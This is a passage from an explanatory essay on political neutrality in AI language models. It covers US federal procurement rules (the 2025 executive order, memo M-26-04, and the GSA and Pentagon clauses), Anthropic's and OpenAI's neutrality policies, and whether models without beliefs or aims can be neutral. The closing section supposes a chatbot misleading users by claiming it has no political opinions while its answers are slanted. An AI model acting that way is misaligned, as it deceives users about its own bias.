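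A model can make it matter less whether a question is classed as settled or open by reporting how much agreement there is, and among whom. Readers can check claims such as "nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing the warming" and "economists disagree about the size of the job losses." People can still argue about whose agreement is relevant, but they can see what the model relied on.

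### The US federal standard

The US government has written a definition of neutrality into its purchasing rules. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), limits agencies to buying LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

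The order also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. This rule mainly concerns intent, so it wouldn't cover a slant that a model picked up unintentionally from web text, although the broader demand for a nonpartisan tool might. The exception for judgements that users can find out about resembles what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. Vendors can meet that part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

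Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the principles in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must put them into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. At a minimum they must ask vendors for:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, risks and test results
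- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Agencies may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, such as results from testing a model with paired political prompts, or a list of changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The memorandum sets no maximum level of slant and doesn't specify which beliefs are dogmas. It was issued on 11 December 2025, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and expires two years after issue unless the budget office decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

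Agencies have since adopted the standard in different forms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, dropped most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles" and partisan judgements from its contract clause. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may test models for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A day later, the Pentagon issued templates for applying the principles to its own purchases and a memo that describes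 compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The order argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but shouldn't buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. Hall calls the budget office's guidance "a reasonable start".

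Industry critics doubt that contractors can comply with GSA's clause. Commenting on an earlier draft, a coalition of contractors objected that companies that only supply or operate someone else's model cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Companies also complained that terms such as "unbiased AI principles" were vague. GSA's change to "reasonable efforts" partly addresses the first complaint, but the government's open-ended right to choose what it tests for makes the vagueness worse.

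Stray objects that the White House required neutral AI without defining it. The order does give examples, but these are also a problem, because it counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. How common these things are, and how much they matter, is partly a factual question. A model that followed the evidence might have to use the concepts, and an official could cite the order to call that a dogma. Vought's memorandum restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes the text more even-handed, but it implements the same order.

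Enforcement could also be partisan. Hall wrote while the administration was cutting Anthropic out of federal contracts in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was also promising that his department's AI would "not be woke". Hall warned that the worst outcome would be officials using bias tests to punish companies whose politics they disliked. A published test with a fixed threshold would give officials less room to do that than a right to assess whatever they choose.

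### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

In its published account of how Claude should behave, Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to "rightly" see Claude as fair and trustworthy. The word "rightly" adds a condition to Stray's proposal, because approval from both sides wouldn't be enough if both had overlooked an error. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and, like most professionals who deal with the public, avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. It should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

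In Claude's system prompt, Anthropic also writes that Claude should be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", Fortune (2025) reports. To pass, someone must describe an opposing view so well that its supporters would accept the description as their own. Anthropic says it has also trained models since early 2024 not to write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Of these rules, this one comes closest to neutrality of effect, though the word "unduly" still allows a good argument to change someone's mind.

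Anthropic writes that its approach to Claude's ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". Where full neutrality is unavailable or undesirable, it aims for value judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the rules for its models' behaviour, in February 2025. According to OpenAI's summary, models should not steer users with an agenda and should be objective by default. The blogger thezvi lists the more specific rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Models should take an objective point of view and be able to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and they must not help with targeted manipulation of political views. The first two are user-level rules, so a user can ask for a one-sided speech.

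Stray argues that "objectivity" is too vague to serve as the main standard, since a writer can mislead people with only true statements by choosing which facts to mention and how to frame them. OpenAI's later bias test partly addresses this, because it penalises models for covering one side more fully than the other. But neither company's rules specify how much space an argument deserves, or when a consensus is strong enough to leave the other side out, so the models and their raters have to decide case by case.

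### Neutrality without beliefs

Like the dictionary with the slanted definition of a strike, a model can be biased in procedure or effect without believing anything. The corresponding kinds of neutrality don't require beliefs either. For example, a coin toss is a fair way to decide which team kicks off, although a coin has no beliefs.

Neutrality can also be a matter of aims. A stone has no wish to see either candidate win an election, but it would be strange to praise it for staying neutral. People praise a referee who supports one of the teams and still awards penalties against it, because she could have favoured her team and chose not to. If LLMs have no aims, they are neutral in aim only in the way a stone is, and the aims that matter are those of the developers, the businesses that write system prompts, and the users. The executive order takes this approach by applying its rule against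 intentional encoding to developers.

If some models have aims, a model could be partisan in a fuller sense, by choosing its arguments because they would win support for the carbon tax. Ward's counterfactual test, applied to a reader who already supports the tax, could provide evidence of this. A model could also aim at fairness itself. Training it to be even-handed might give it that aim, or only a habit of writing "on the other hand" about familiar topics. In disputes that the training didn't cover, a model that aimed at fairness should look for the missing side, while a model with only the habit might not.

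Whether a chatbot has beliefs also affects what it can honestly say about itself. Suppose it tells a user that it has no political opinions. If deflationists are right, this is true, but it may mislead the user into thinking that its answers have no slant. If functionalists are right, it may be false, because the model could have internal states that work as political opinions. Declining to give an opinion avoids both problems, just as a doctor who won't tell patients how she votes hasn't deceived them. A developer who doesn't know whether a model has opinions can train it to decline in the same way and publish measurements of how its answers lean.
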